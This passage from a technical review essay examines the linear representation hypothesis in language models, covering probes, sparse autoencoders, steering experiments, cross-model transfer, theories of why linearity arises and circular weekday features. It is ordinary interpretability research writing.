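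The k² comes from adding up small overlaps. Suppose we choose the representation vectors at random and use each one as its own probe. The errors from k features can all have the same sign, so each overlap has to stay below ε/k. Overlaps between random vectors shrink only as 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The lower bound shows that no other choice of vectors and probes can need far fewer dimensions. With too few dimensions, some probe must have sizeable overlaps with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so a text that activates those k features will push the reading's error above ε.

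Even so, linear reading is compatible with a lot of superposition. For a fixed k, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of m, so going from one million features to two million adds about 5%. But a layer can't easily increase the number of features active at once.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't change the rate of growth. If the ReLU's output is positive exactly when a feature is present, the linear score before it must already be higher for texts with the feature than for texts without it. ReLU never reverses the order of the scores, so it could remove the small errors in the pentagon but couldn't help when the absent feature had the highest score.

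These bounds cover the worst combination of active features, which may be rare. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) considers one fixed set of k active features whose vectors are random. Some overlaps are then positive and others negative, so they largely cancel. The total interference grows like √k rather than k, so dimensions on the order of k log m are enough with high probability. For a million features, an error of 0.5, no noise and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula, including its constants, gives about 1,500 dimensions for k = 10 and 15,300 for k = 100. These sizes are far more plausible for a language model than the worst-case 22,000 and 2.2 million.

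A trained model's vectors aren't random, however. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because they often occur together. The overlap helps when they do, but it would also make a text about Christmas in July look a little like one about December. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) emphasises that interference depends on how often features are active together as well as on the angle between their vectors. Two features with nearly the same vector don't cause this kind of confusion if they never occur in the same text.

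### Which vector is the feature's direction?

Accurate reading depends on each probe vector being nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. It doesn't require unrelated features to have perpendicular directions, though researchers often say they should. Park and colleagues chose their causal inner product to make the directions of separable concepts perpendicular.

Garg and colleagues show that probes can work even when all the representation vectors point in similar directions and each feature's probe vector is nearly perpendicular to its representation vector. Their construction starts with nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ of length 1, and two more vectors, a\* and b\*, that are nearly perpendicular to them and to each other. The representation vectors are aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a\*, and the probe vectors are bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b\*. Any two representation vectors then have a cosine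 of about 0.9, as do any two probe vectors, while a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1. The probes still work because bᵢ · aⱼ is close to 0 for different features and close to 1 for the same one. However, the starting vectors have to be even closer to perpendicular, which multiplies the number of dimensions in the proof by 256.

This construction doesn't describe any trained model, and its strangeness depends on long vectors. If every aᵢ and bᵢ has length at most 1, then as the reading error goes to zero, the two vectors for each feature must converge and the vectors for different features must become perpendicular. The cat example falls in between, with a probe of length 1.25 and a cosine of 0.8 between a_cat and b_cat.

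When a researcher reports "the direction" for a concept, we need to know which of the concept's two vectors they mean. A difference of means is closer to the representation vector aᵢ. If the other features are equally active on average in both sets of examples, their contributions cancel in the subtraction and leave a multiple of aᵢ. A trained probe is closer to bᵢ, because it tilts away from directions in which the activations vary for other reasons.

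Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this distinction in three open models. They built a series of directions running from a probe that adjusts for variation within each class to the difference of means, and compared how well each direction steered while holding its effect on unrelated text constant. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

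For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between them steered better than either. Most of that advantage disappeared when probing and steering used the same kind of text. Even then, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was, for both concepts and in all three models. But the size of the gap must depend on the setup, because the probe and the difference of means detected concepts almost equally well in Wu and colleagues' tests.

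### What a sparse autoencoder takes for granted

A sparse autoencoder relies on both claims. It rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of its decoder vectors, which assumes linear representation. To find the weights, it takes the dot product of the activation with an encoder vector for each feature and then applies a threshold, which assumes linear accessibility. The decoder vectors correspond to the aᵢ and the encoder vectors to the bᵢ. Garg and colleagues say there has been some confusion about which set contains the "true" feature vectors. Their answer is that each feature has one vector in each set.

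In practice, the directions used to store and read a feature differ. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine of 0.57 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. The cosine was lower for features that closely resembled others, as we would expect if their encoder vectors had to differ more from their decoder vectors to reduce interference. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found an average of about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B, and much lower values in Llama-3.1-8B. Elhage and colleagues avoided the issue in their toy network by using the same matrix W to store and read features.

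An autoencoder can also learn the right decoder vector for a feature but the wrong encoder vector. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes features like this, whose encoder almost never activates because other features usually score higher. A test that only compares decoder vectors with known directions would count such a feature as a success.

There is some disagreement about which half is the bigger problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on synthetic data in which certain features never appeared together, and the autoencoders failed when those features were combined. Vompa suggests that the linear encoder could be responsible. But the failure remained when Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with a non-linear method that solves for the feature values separately for each input. Recovery became nearly perfect only when they also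 supplied the true representation vectors. In their experiments, at least, the autoencoder had learned the wrong aᵢ, and improving how the features were read could not correct for that.

Learning the right aᵢ is hard partly because f = Az doesn't determine them. For any invertible matrix M, the vectors in AM and the feature values M⁻¹z produce the same activations. Sparsity can rule out the alternatives. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg stop requiring linear accessibility and assume only that the features are sparse and that some method can recover them. They prove that if enough combinations of features occur, any smaller set of vectors that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

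If such a set of features exists, sparse autoencoders of different sizes should find many of the same ones. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger autoencoder. The features were more stable across sizes than earlier work had suggested, but a match between two autoencoders doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

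## The evidence that concepts are directions

Most of the evidence that concepts are directions comes from probes, which need only labelled examples and recorded activations. Steering experiments take more work but can also show whether a direction affects the model's output. There are also theorems about why training would produce directions.

### A board game and a set of facts

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model only on sequences of moves. The model learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy, so it presumably represented the positions of the discs somehow. They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes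 did better than linear ones, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) changed the labels instead of the probe. They labeled each square "mine" if it held a disc of the player about to move, "yours" if it held an opponent's disc, and "empty" otherwise. Linear probes could recover these labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) uses the same labels and reports probe accuracy rising from 90.8% at the first of eight layers to 99.5% at the sixth.

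The labels matter so much because a linear probe can only add up contributions, not multiply them. If we write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, then the colour of a disc is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black. A linear probe can't compute this product even if it can read both numbers perfectly.

When a linear probe fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong feature. That is a fair point about Othello, but the same explanation is available for any failed probe, which makes the weak version of the hypothesis hard to refute. The relative coding has held up in later work. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

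Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models recall facts. For a relation such as countries and their capitals, they took the activation s at the subject ("France") and approximated the rest of the model's computation as Ws + b, using the same matrix W and offset b for the whole relation. They measured how often this approximation gave the same answer as the model. It did better than random guessing throughout and predicted the model's answers well for most relations. For companies and their CEOs, however, no linear method agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, although the model, GPT-J, could correctly name the CEOs of 69 companies.

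The matrix was necessary, since adding only a fixed offset to s, as in the king-and-queen arithmetic, did poorly. The results are good evidence that much of the model's recall is linear in the subject's activation, but they don't show that "capital of" is a direction.

### Why a good probe proves little by itself

A linear classifier in d dimensions can fit any labelling of d + 1 examples, unless the examples all lie on one hyperplane. With 4,096-dimensional activations, a probe can therefore perfectly fit 4,097 texts labelled by coin toss. This is why researchers report accuracy on held-out examples.

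A probe that classifies words as nouns or verbs could do well by memorising the words if the test sentences contain the same words as the training sentences. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they give each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on the real ones, its accuracy on nouns and verbs is weak evidence about how the model represents grammar.

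A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which the player combines six given numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search, including dead ends and backtracking. Early in the search, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end they did so with an AUC of about 0.94.

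They then tried to improve the model's reasoning by steering with the probe vectors, differences of means, and vectors optimised directly to make correct final answers more likely. None consistently helped. The model may still use the information, and steering may have failed because a vector for "on the right track" doesn't specify which two numbers to combine next. But nobody could have predicted from the AUC of 0.94 that steering would fail.

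The same gap appears in larger models. When Sadeghi and Becker probed Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B for truthfulness, the best direction had an AUC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. At each layer, they also added the difference of means, scaled to a tenth of the activation's length, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. The increase was 0.455 at layer 10 and 0.011 at layer 28. A probe could still detect truthfulness at layer 28, but adding the difference of means there barely changed the answer.

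### What steering adds

A probe may rely on anything that happens to vary with the concept in its training texts. In a steering experiment, the researcher adds a vector, so any difference in the output must come from that vector. Nanda and colleagues added vectors to change a model's representation of an Othello board, and could accurately control the model's behaviour. Othello suits this test particularly well because anyone can work out which moves would be legal on the altered board.

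Language has no such rulebook, so the experiments need other controls. One is to compare the concept's vector with a random vector that disturbs the model equally. Sadeghi and Becker did this with factual questions to which three models could reply "I don't know". They computed the difference of means between questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once, then steered towards the first group.

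The most interesting cases were wrong answers that the model did not give consistently when asked again. Steering raised the share of these that became "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random vector. The direction clearly mattered, though even a random vector sometimes changed an uncertain answer. Steering had little effect on wrong answers that the model repeated consistently, with increases of 5, 4 and 2 points.

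A successful experiment of this kind doesn't show that other concepts stay the same, which the intervention sense of the hypothesis requires, because a count of "I don't know" replies doesn't test that. Steering can also fail on some inputs even when it works on average. Nor does the experiment show that the model normally moves its activations along the vector the researcher added, because other vectors might have produced the same effect.

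### From the best probe to the difference of means

The series of directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared, running from a probe to the difference of means, comes from one formula:

w ∝ (Σ + rI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference of means, and Σ is the covariance within each class, which measures how much the activations vary among examples with the same label. I is the identity matrix, and the number r sets the position in the series. When r is very large, Σ has little effect and w points along Δμ. When r is small, w gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot.

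Suppose the two class means differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. With r = 0, w points along (1, 9), giving little weight to the noisy first coordinate. With r = 5, the average of the two variances, w points along (3, 7), and with r = 50 it points along (51, 59), within about 4 degrees of Δμ. If both classes are normally distributed, projecting onto (1, 9) gives an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for Δμ. But moving a point along (1, 9) changes the second coordinate nine times as much as the first, even though the classes differ equally in both.

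Sadeghi and Becker used 5,882 true and false answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions to study truthfulness, and 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews to study sentiment. They tested 14 directions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little before the middle of each model. To measure steering towards positive sentiment, they cut each review short, added "Overall, the experience was", and compared the odds of words such as "great" and "terrible".

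To equalize the side effects, they adjusted the strength of each direction until all of them changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same average amount. This is a sensible control, but directions that change predictions equally on Wikipedia may not do so on the reviews.

Probing worked best when r was close to the average variance, as with (3, 7) in the example, while steering worked best when r was 10 to 316 times as large. To check that this did not depend on the layer, the comparison was repeated at ten depths in all three models for both concepts. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means than the best probes did, though in four of those 59 the two groups of near-best directions overlapped. The remaining combination was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the difference of means didn't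 steer at all.

Rotating the activation towards a direction, instead of adding a vector, produced the same order in all four of the six cases where rotation could disturb the model enough for a comparison.

Most of this can be explained by a simple calculation that assumes the output responds only to the part of the push along Δμ. Directions near the best probe had a cosine with Δμ of only 0.25 to 0.46. The limit on side effects allowed a push there 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along Δμ, which isn't enough to make up for the low cosine. The calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept. It underestimated how well some directions between the two ends would steer, so the part of the push at right angles to Δμ must sometimes contribute.

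A direction can be good for steering even if it is a poor probe. In Gemma, the difference of means for truthfulness had an AUC of only 0.596 as a probe, little better than chance, but was among the best directions for steering.

These results cover only two concepts and one series of directions, so a vector outside that series might steer better. The 60 combinations are also not fully independent, because neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations. I still think the basic separation is well established for these models, because it depended so little on the layer.

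### Carrying a direction into another model

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction from one model works in another. LLaMA and Gemma use activations of different lengths, so one can't simply copy the vector across. They fitted a linear map that predicts the activation of model B from that of model A on the same text, using 12,800 pieces of neutral text and no concept labels:

h_B ≈ M h_A + m

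A steering vector v is a change in the activation. If h_A changes by v, the prediction for h_B changes by Mv, so Mv is the vector to add in model B. A probe vector w needs a different rule, because its job is to turn an activation into a score. For this they fitted a second map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + n, which gives

w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + n) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + constant

The probe for model B is therefore Nᵀw. Using the steering rule for probes gave near-chance results in every transfer into Gemma.

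With the right rules, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probe. The transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own difference-of-means vector. Steering lost more than probing in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which covered two concepts for each of six ordered pairs of models.

The evidence for this second difference is weaker than the count suggests. An AUC can't exceed 1, so a probe already close to that limit can lose a good deal of separation without losing much AUC. On a scale without this limit, steering lost more in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment much less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

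The transfers show that a steering direction needn't be unique. The sentiment vectors from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference of means, so both were nearly at right angles to it, but they still produced about 70% of its effect. Most of Gemma's difference of means seems to have little to do with sentiment.

### Why training might produce directions

These experiments don't explain why a network trained to predict the next word would represent anything linearly. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of text in which every concept is either on or off. A text fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The next word then reveals the value of every concept.

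Their first theorem assumes that the odds of a concept are the same in every text that leaves it open, whatever the values of the other concepts. After any such text, the odds of "queen" over "king" then equal the odds of "actress" over "actor". The log of each ratio is, as before, the dot product of the final activation with the offset between the two words' output vectors. The two offsets therefore have the same dot product with all of these activations, so they are identical within the space that the activations span. The assumption holds for independent concepts but often fails for real ones. For example, a text about nurses may leave gender open and still make one gender much more likely.

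The second argument concerns texts that do settle the concept. If a text makes the next word female, the model should give "king" a probability of zero relative to "queen". The softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing the dot product between the activation and the offset. Many offsets would allow this, and gradient descent tends to find one of them.

For example, suppose the activation is (2, 1) for texts that call for a female word and (−2, 1) for texts that call for a male one. An offset of (1, 0.5) has dot products of 2.5 and −1.5 with these activations, and an offset of (1, 0) has 2 and −2. Both offsets give the right signs, so making either one longer would improve the predictions. But under gradient descent, the offset turns towards the direction of (1, 0) as it grows, wherever it started. That direction depends only on the activations, which are the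 same for "king" and "queen" as for "actor" and "actress", so all the offsets for gender end up parallel.

Jiang and colleagues prove this for a small part of the training problem, with a single concept, fixed activations, a simplified loss and unlimited training. If the activations are trained too, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths, the embedding and unembedding directions also converge. That could explain why the ordinary dot product did nearly as well as the causal inner product in Park and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-2.

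In simulations with three to seven randomly connected concepts, the offsets for a concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues compared the activations of the same sentences in two languages. The average differences lined up better with the matching word-pair directions than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. So the mechanism probably operates in language models, but we can't tell from the proof how much of their geometry it explains.

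### What the output probabilities determine

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, do not follow the course of training. They assume that the model has learned the true next-word probabilities and ask what its final activation must then look like. Their answer is

λ(x) ≈ R [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b

where λ(x) is the final activation for the text x, and each c is one combination of concept values, such as "female and French". The matrix R and the offset b are the same for all texts. If two texts each determine their concepts almost completely and differ only in gender, the difference between their activations depends only on the change in the probabilities for gender. From this, Liu and colleagues derive concept directions, steering vectors and linear probes.

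The result needs several more assumptions. The diversity condition is mild and requires that the offsets between the output vectors of some set of words span the whole space. The text and the next word together must also almost determine the concepts. If they don't determine them completely, the words in that set must meet two further conditions. Learning which of these words came next must shift the probabilities of the concepts only slightly, and replacing one of the words with another after a given text must not change the probability of any combination of concepts by a large factor. Liu and colleagues give intuitive reasons for these last two conditions, but it is hard to see how to check them for real text.

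Their test on language models is not very demanding. For the 27 word-pair concepts from Park and colleagues, they compared each concept's offset with the weights of a linear classifier for every concept. The offsets lined up with the classifiers for their own concepts and much less with the others. But they had trained the classifiers on the same word pairs, and unrelated concepts would overlap little by chance alone.

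Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, address a different question, which is whether two models that give the same probabilities must have the same linear properties. Under suitable conditions, such a property holds in all of these models or in none. A simple version of the argument uses the diversity condition. If two models agree on the log-odds of every word y against some reference word y₀, then

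λ · (γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = λ′ · (γ′(y) − γ′(y₀))

where γ is a word's output vector and the primes mark the second model. With enough different words, one can solve these equations for λ′, and the solution is λ′ = Tλ, with the same matrix T for every text. A linear map keeps parallel differences parallel. If changing "He" to "She" moves the first model's activation in the same direction in every text, it does so in the second model as well, although the angle between that direction and the one for French may be different.

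This explains why models could agree about what is linear, but not why anything is linear. It also applies only to models with identical probabilities. Two separately trained models never quite meet that condition, and fine-tuning is meant to change the probabilities.

### Linearity depends on the data

If linear structure comes from learning the right probabilities, a model should have less of it for facts it has rarely seen. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that how linearly a model represents a factual relation, such as the one that takes "France" to "Paris", is highly correlated with how often the subject and object occur together in the pretraining data. The correlation was high at every stage of pretraining, so it isn't only due to later, more capable versions of the model being more linear. Linearity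 was also highly correlated with how accurately the model answered questions about the relation when given examples in its prompt.

These are correlations, and frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately produce linear representations by ensuring that the training data mention a fact often enough. Doing so would directly test whether frequency is the cause. Even if frequency is not the cause, whether a model represents a relation linearly seems to depend on the relation and the data, rather than being a general property of transformers.

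### Which of the three senses the evidence supports

The measurement sense of the hypothesis has the broadest support, since linear probes can predict the state of each square on an Othello board, whether a statement is true, and the sentiment of a text from a model's activations. Many of these results come from middle layers, which the theorems don't cover.

The best evidence for the subspace sense is still the word-pair offsets that Park and colleagues measured in LLaMA-2. The theorems give some reason to expect such offsets at the last layer. The factual relations don't quite fit, because Hernandez and colleagues needed a matrix rather than an offset for each relation.

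The intervention sense has strong support in one respect, because adding the right vector changes the intended behaviour far more than adding a random one does. The requirement that separable concepts stay the same has been tested much less. Park and colleagues checked it for a few words at the last layer, while Sadeghi and Becker limited the total disturbance on neutral text without checking which concepts changed.

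## The evidence that some representations are not single fixed directions

The days of the week form a cycle, so a model that placed them in order along one direction would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. Cyclic concepts are therefore a natural place to look for features that need more than one dimension.

### The week as a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, in calendar order, and the months as another. GPT-2 also has a circle for the years of the twentieth century. They found the circles using sparse autoencoders, which can use only a few decoder vectors at a time and so need many similar ones to cover a circle. They grouped decoder vectors by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time,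 and looked at the resulting shapes.

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into features that vary independently or features that are never active together. Latitude and longitude together take two dimensions, but they may just be two independent features. Breeds of dog may take many dimensions, but if only one breed is active at a time, each could be a feature of its own. A full circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. On a unit circle, for example, if one coordinate is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8.

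If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, no single steering vector means "two days later". For example, if Monday is day 0 and day k sits at an angle of k × 360/7 degrees on a circle of radius 1, then "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees. Monday is at (1, 0) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97), so the vector from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). The vector from Thursday to Saturday is (0.68, −1.41), which points almost the opposite way. Adding the Monday-to-Wednesday vector to Thursday gives (−2.12, 1.41), whose angle is still closest to Thursday's.

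The models use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly. Engels and colleagues then moved the activation's position on the circle to that of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

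A model can represent the months in a circle but add them as ordinary numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B, which also represents the months in a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal addition, rather than every 12. The two findings are compatible because replacing a point on the circle tests where the model gets the starting month, not how it does the sum.

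### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle is a single continuous feature, the points between two days should also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week, then steered the model along it at layer 2 in equal steps. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Small changes at layer 2 also had the least effect on layer 28 at the seven days. These insensitive regions extended inwards and outwards from the curve, like the spokes of a wheel.

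Earlier work found low sensitivity where activations normally occur, which suggests that the model treats the days of the week as seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues draw this inference cautiously, because nobody fully understands what causes the insensitive regions. The scores for the weekday names also explain a substantial part, but not all, of the pattern.

The time-of-day results are easier to interpret. The model mostly represented the hour along a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle. In sentences giving an hour and a day, the hour moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as the hour did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours, or about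 a minute. An equally large push outside the plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

The points between days do not seem to represent uncertainty about which day it is. When Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. At even odds, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain.

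The weekdays may not need a two-dimensional feature. The model could instead have seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, arranged in a plane much as the toy network arranged five features in a pentagon. Neighbouring days would have a cosine of about 0.62, but the interference would do little harm because a token rarely refers to two days at once. The calendar order fits either account, because correlations in the training data can produce a cyclical arrangement, as Gupta and colleagues note. They also point out that weekdays are discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

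It is also unclear how common such features are. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 decoder vectors by how irreducible they looked, the circles for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th, but they found few other high-scoring groups that they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or have more than two dimensions, or whether their search missed them.

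### Clusters instead of directions

Researchers can also look for concepts without assuming they are linear. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) sampled 100,000 token positions from 5,000 sentences and scaled each activation to length 1. They reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a non-linear method designed to keep neighbouring points together. A clustering algorithm then found dense groups of tokens, such as month names or prepositions, and left the remaining tokens unassigned. Each group counts as a concept. It can have any shape, and a token can belong to it partially.

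The alignment score measures how similarly two layers or two models group the same tokens. For every pair of tokens, it compares how similar their memberships are in the first clustering with how similar they are in the second. The score is 1 minus the average difference, so identical groupings score 1. This method doesn't require matching up the concepts first.

They applied this to nine checkpoints (saved versions of models) from the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Tulu families. They first checked whether each layer's best match was a layer next to it. The best match was nearly always a neighbour under both their score and the linear measures, but neighbours stood out more clearly under their score. They were 2.5 standard deviations above a layer's average score, compared with 1.3 for a standard linear measure and 1.9 for one based on principal components. Qwen models of different sizes aligned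 well with each other, while Qwen and Llama aligned weakly. In Qwen, English sentences and their Mandarin translations shared more concepts than mismatched pairs did. This gap was smaller in Llama and almost absent in GPT-2.

These results show that the score is useful for comparing models, but they are weak evidence that the concepts are non-linear. A clustering algorithm can group French words together whether or not they share a direction. Scaling every activation to length 1 discards the information needed to test whether a stronger feature has a longer vector. The clusters also leave out many tokens, since the median share assigned to any concept was only 45%.

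Specht and colleagues also compared four stages of Tulu 3's training: the base model Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest change. The last two stages were the most similar, with alignment scores of about 0.85 at most layers. In most comparisons, alignment dropped between layers 14 and 15, and it dropped more when one of the pair was the base model. Because alignment scores were generally above 0.8, Specht and colleagues suggest that most concepts form during the original training and that fine-tuning modifies them only moderately.

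A score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because unrelated clusterings can also score high. If 40% of tokens belong firmly to one of many clusters and the rest belong to none, two unrelated clusterings would score about 0.64 by a rough calculation. The formula treats two unassigned tokens as identical, and an assigned and an unassigned token as half similar, so the clusterings would agree fully or partly about most pairs by chance. The score also doesn't measure whether directions have moved. If fine-tuning rotated all the activations together, the distances between tokens would stay the same and so, in principle, would their clusters, but a probe from the base model could fail completely.

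### A broader definition of "linear"

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah uses "linear" in a stricter, mathematical sense, in which features add and a stronger feature has a longer vector. The circles are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis under this definition, because a feature can have several dimensions and still meet both conditions.

Engels and colleagues accept this. They call their circles non-linear only in the sense that the subspace containing them has more than one dimension. Their own proposal keeps the sum from the original hypothesis but replaces each single number with a short list:

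h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Here fᵢ might be the two coordinates of a weekday, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span the plane that contains the circle. The planes for different features should be nearly perpendicular. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) define the hypothesis itself to include multi-dimensional shapes, so a circle counts as evidence for it. They found circles, lines and clusters among the features that models use to reason about time.

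Some results from *Spokes, not a Ring* also support the broader definition. In 16-token excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the activations for any one day were widely scattered. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days by the same vector, as we would expect if the contributions of context and weekday add. The shorter vectors for uncertain days also fit the idea that length represents strength.

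The definition still excludes a model that represents Monday with a short vector and Tuesday with a vector ten times as long in the same direction, because making Monday stronger would turn it into Tuesday. Engels and colleagues cite a real example of this kind, from work by Róbert Csordás and co-authors in which recurrent networks learned to store sequences non-linearly. The definition also excludes a model in which "Monday" adds one vector in business news and an unrelated one in recipes, since a feature's contribution is not supposed to depend on what else is present.

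But allowing a representation to have several dimensions gives up the hypothesis's convenient prediction that one vector is enough to change a concept. Moving a weekday forward requires knowing both the plane and the current day. The claim that the weekdays lie in a flat space is also only informative if that space has few dimensions, because any seven points fit in a six-dimensional one, regardless of how the model uses them.

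### When steering vectors fail

Even a concept with only two values can be hard to steer. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that a vector that works on average can have no effect on the answers to some questions and shift others in the opposite direction from the one intended. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for properties of the activations that predict this unreliability.

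The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set about one behaviour. One set tests whether the model prefers immediate rewards, for example by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each question, Braun appended the two answers in turn, recorded the activation at the answer token in layer 13, and subtracted one activation from the other. The steering vector for a behaviour was the average of these differences over 250 questions.

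Across the 36 behaviours, one predictor of more reliable steering was higher agreement between the individual differences and their average, measured by cosine. For example, if two questions give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.995 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it. Both pairs give the same steering vector, but it resembles neither difference in the second pair.

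The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. Braun projected the activations for both kinds onto the steering vector and found that behaviours were easier to steer reliably when the two groups overlapped less. A researcher could check both measures before trying to steer, because they require only the activations used to build the vector.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when the model's representation of a behaviour is not well approximated by one direction, and suggests that many such representations are non-linear. That would explain the results, but the choice of questions could also explain them. If a set labelled with one behaviour actually tests several, the differences will point in different directions even if the model represents each behaviour linearly. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that steerability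 correlated strongly between Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, which suggests that steerability depends more on the questions than on a particular model's geometry. To separate the explanations, one could divide a set on which steering is unreliable into narrower topics and check whether each has its own consistent direction.

Steering can also fail for more mundane reasons, even when the direction is right. The method adds the same amount of the vector to every activation, but some questions may need more than others, and adding too much can produce an activation unlike any the later layers received in training.

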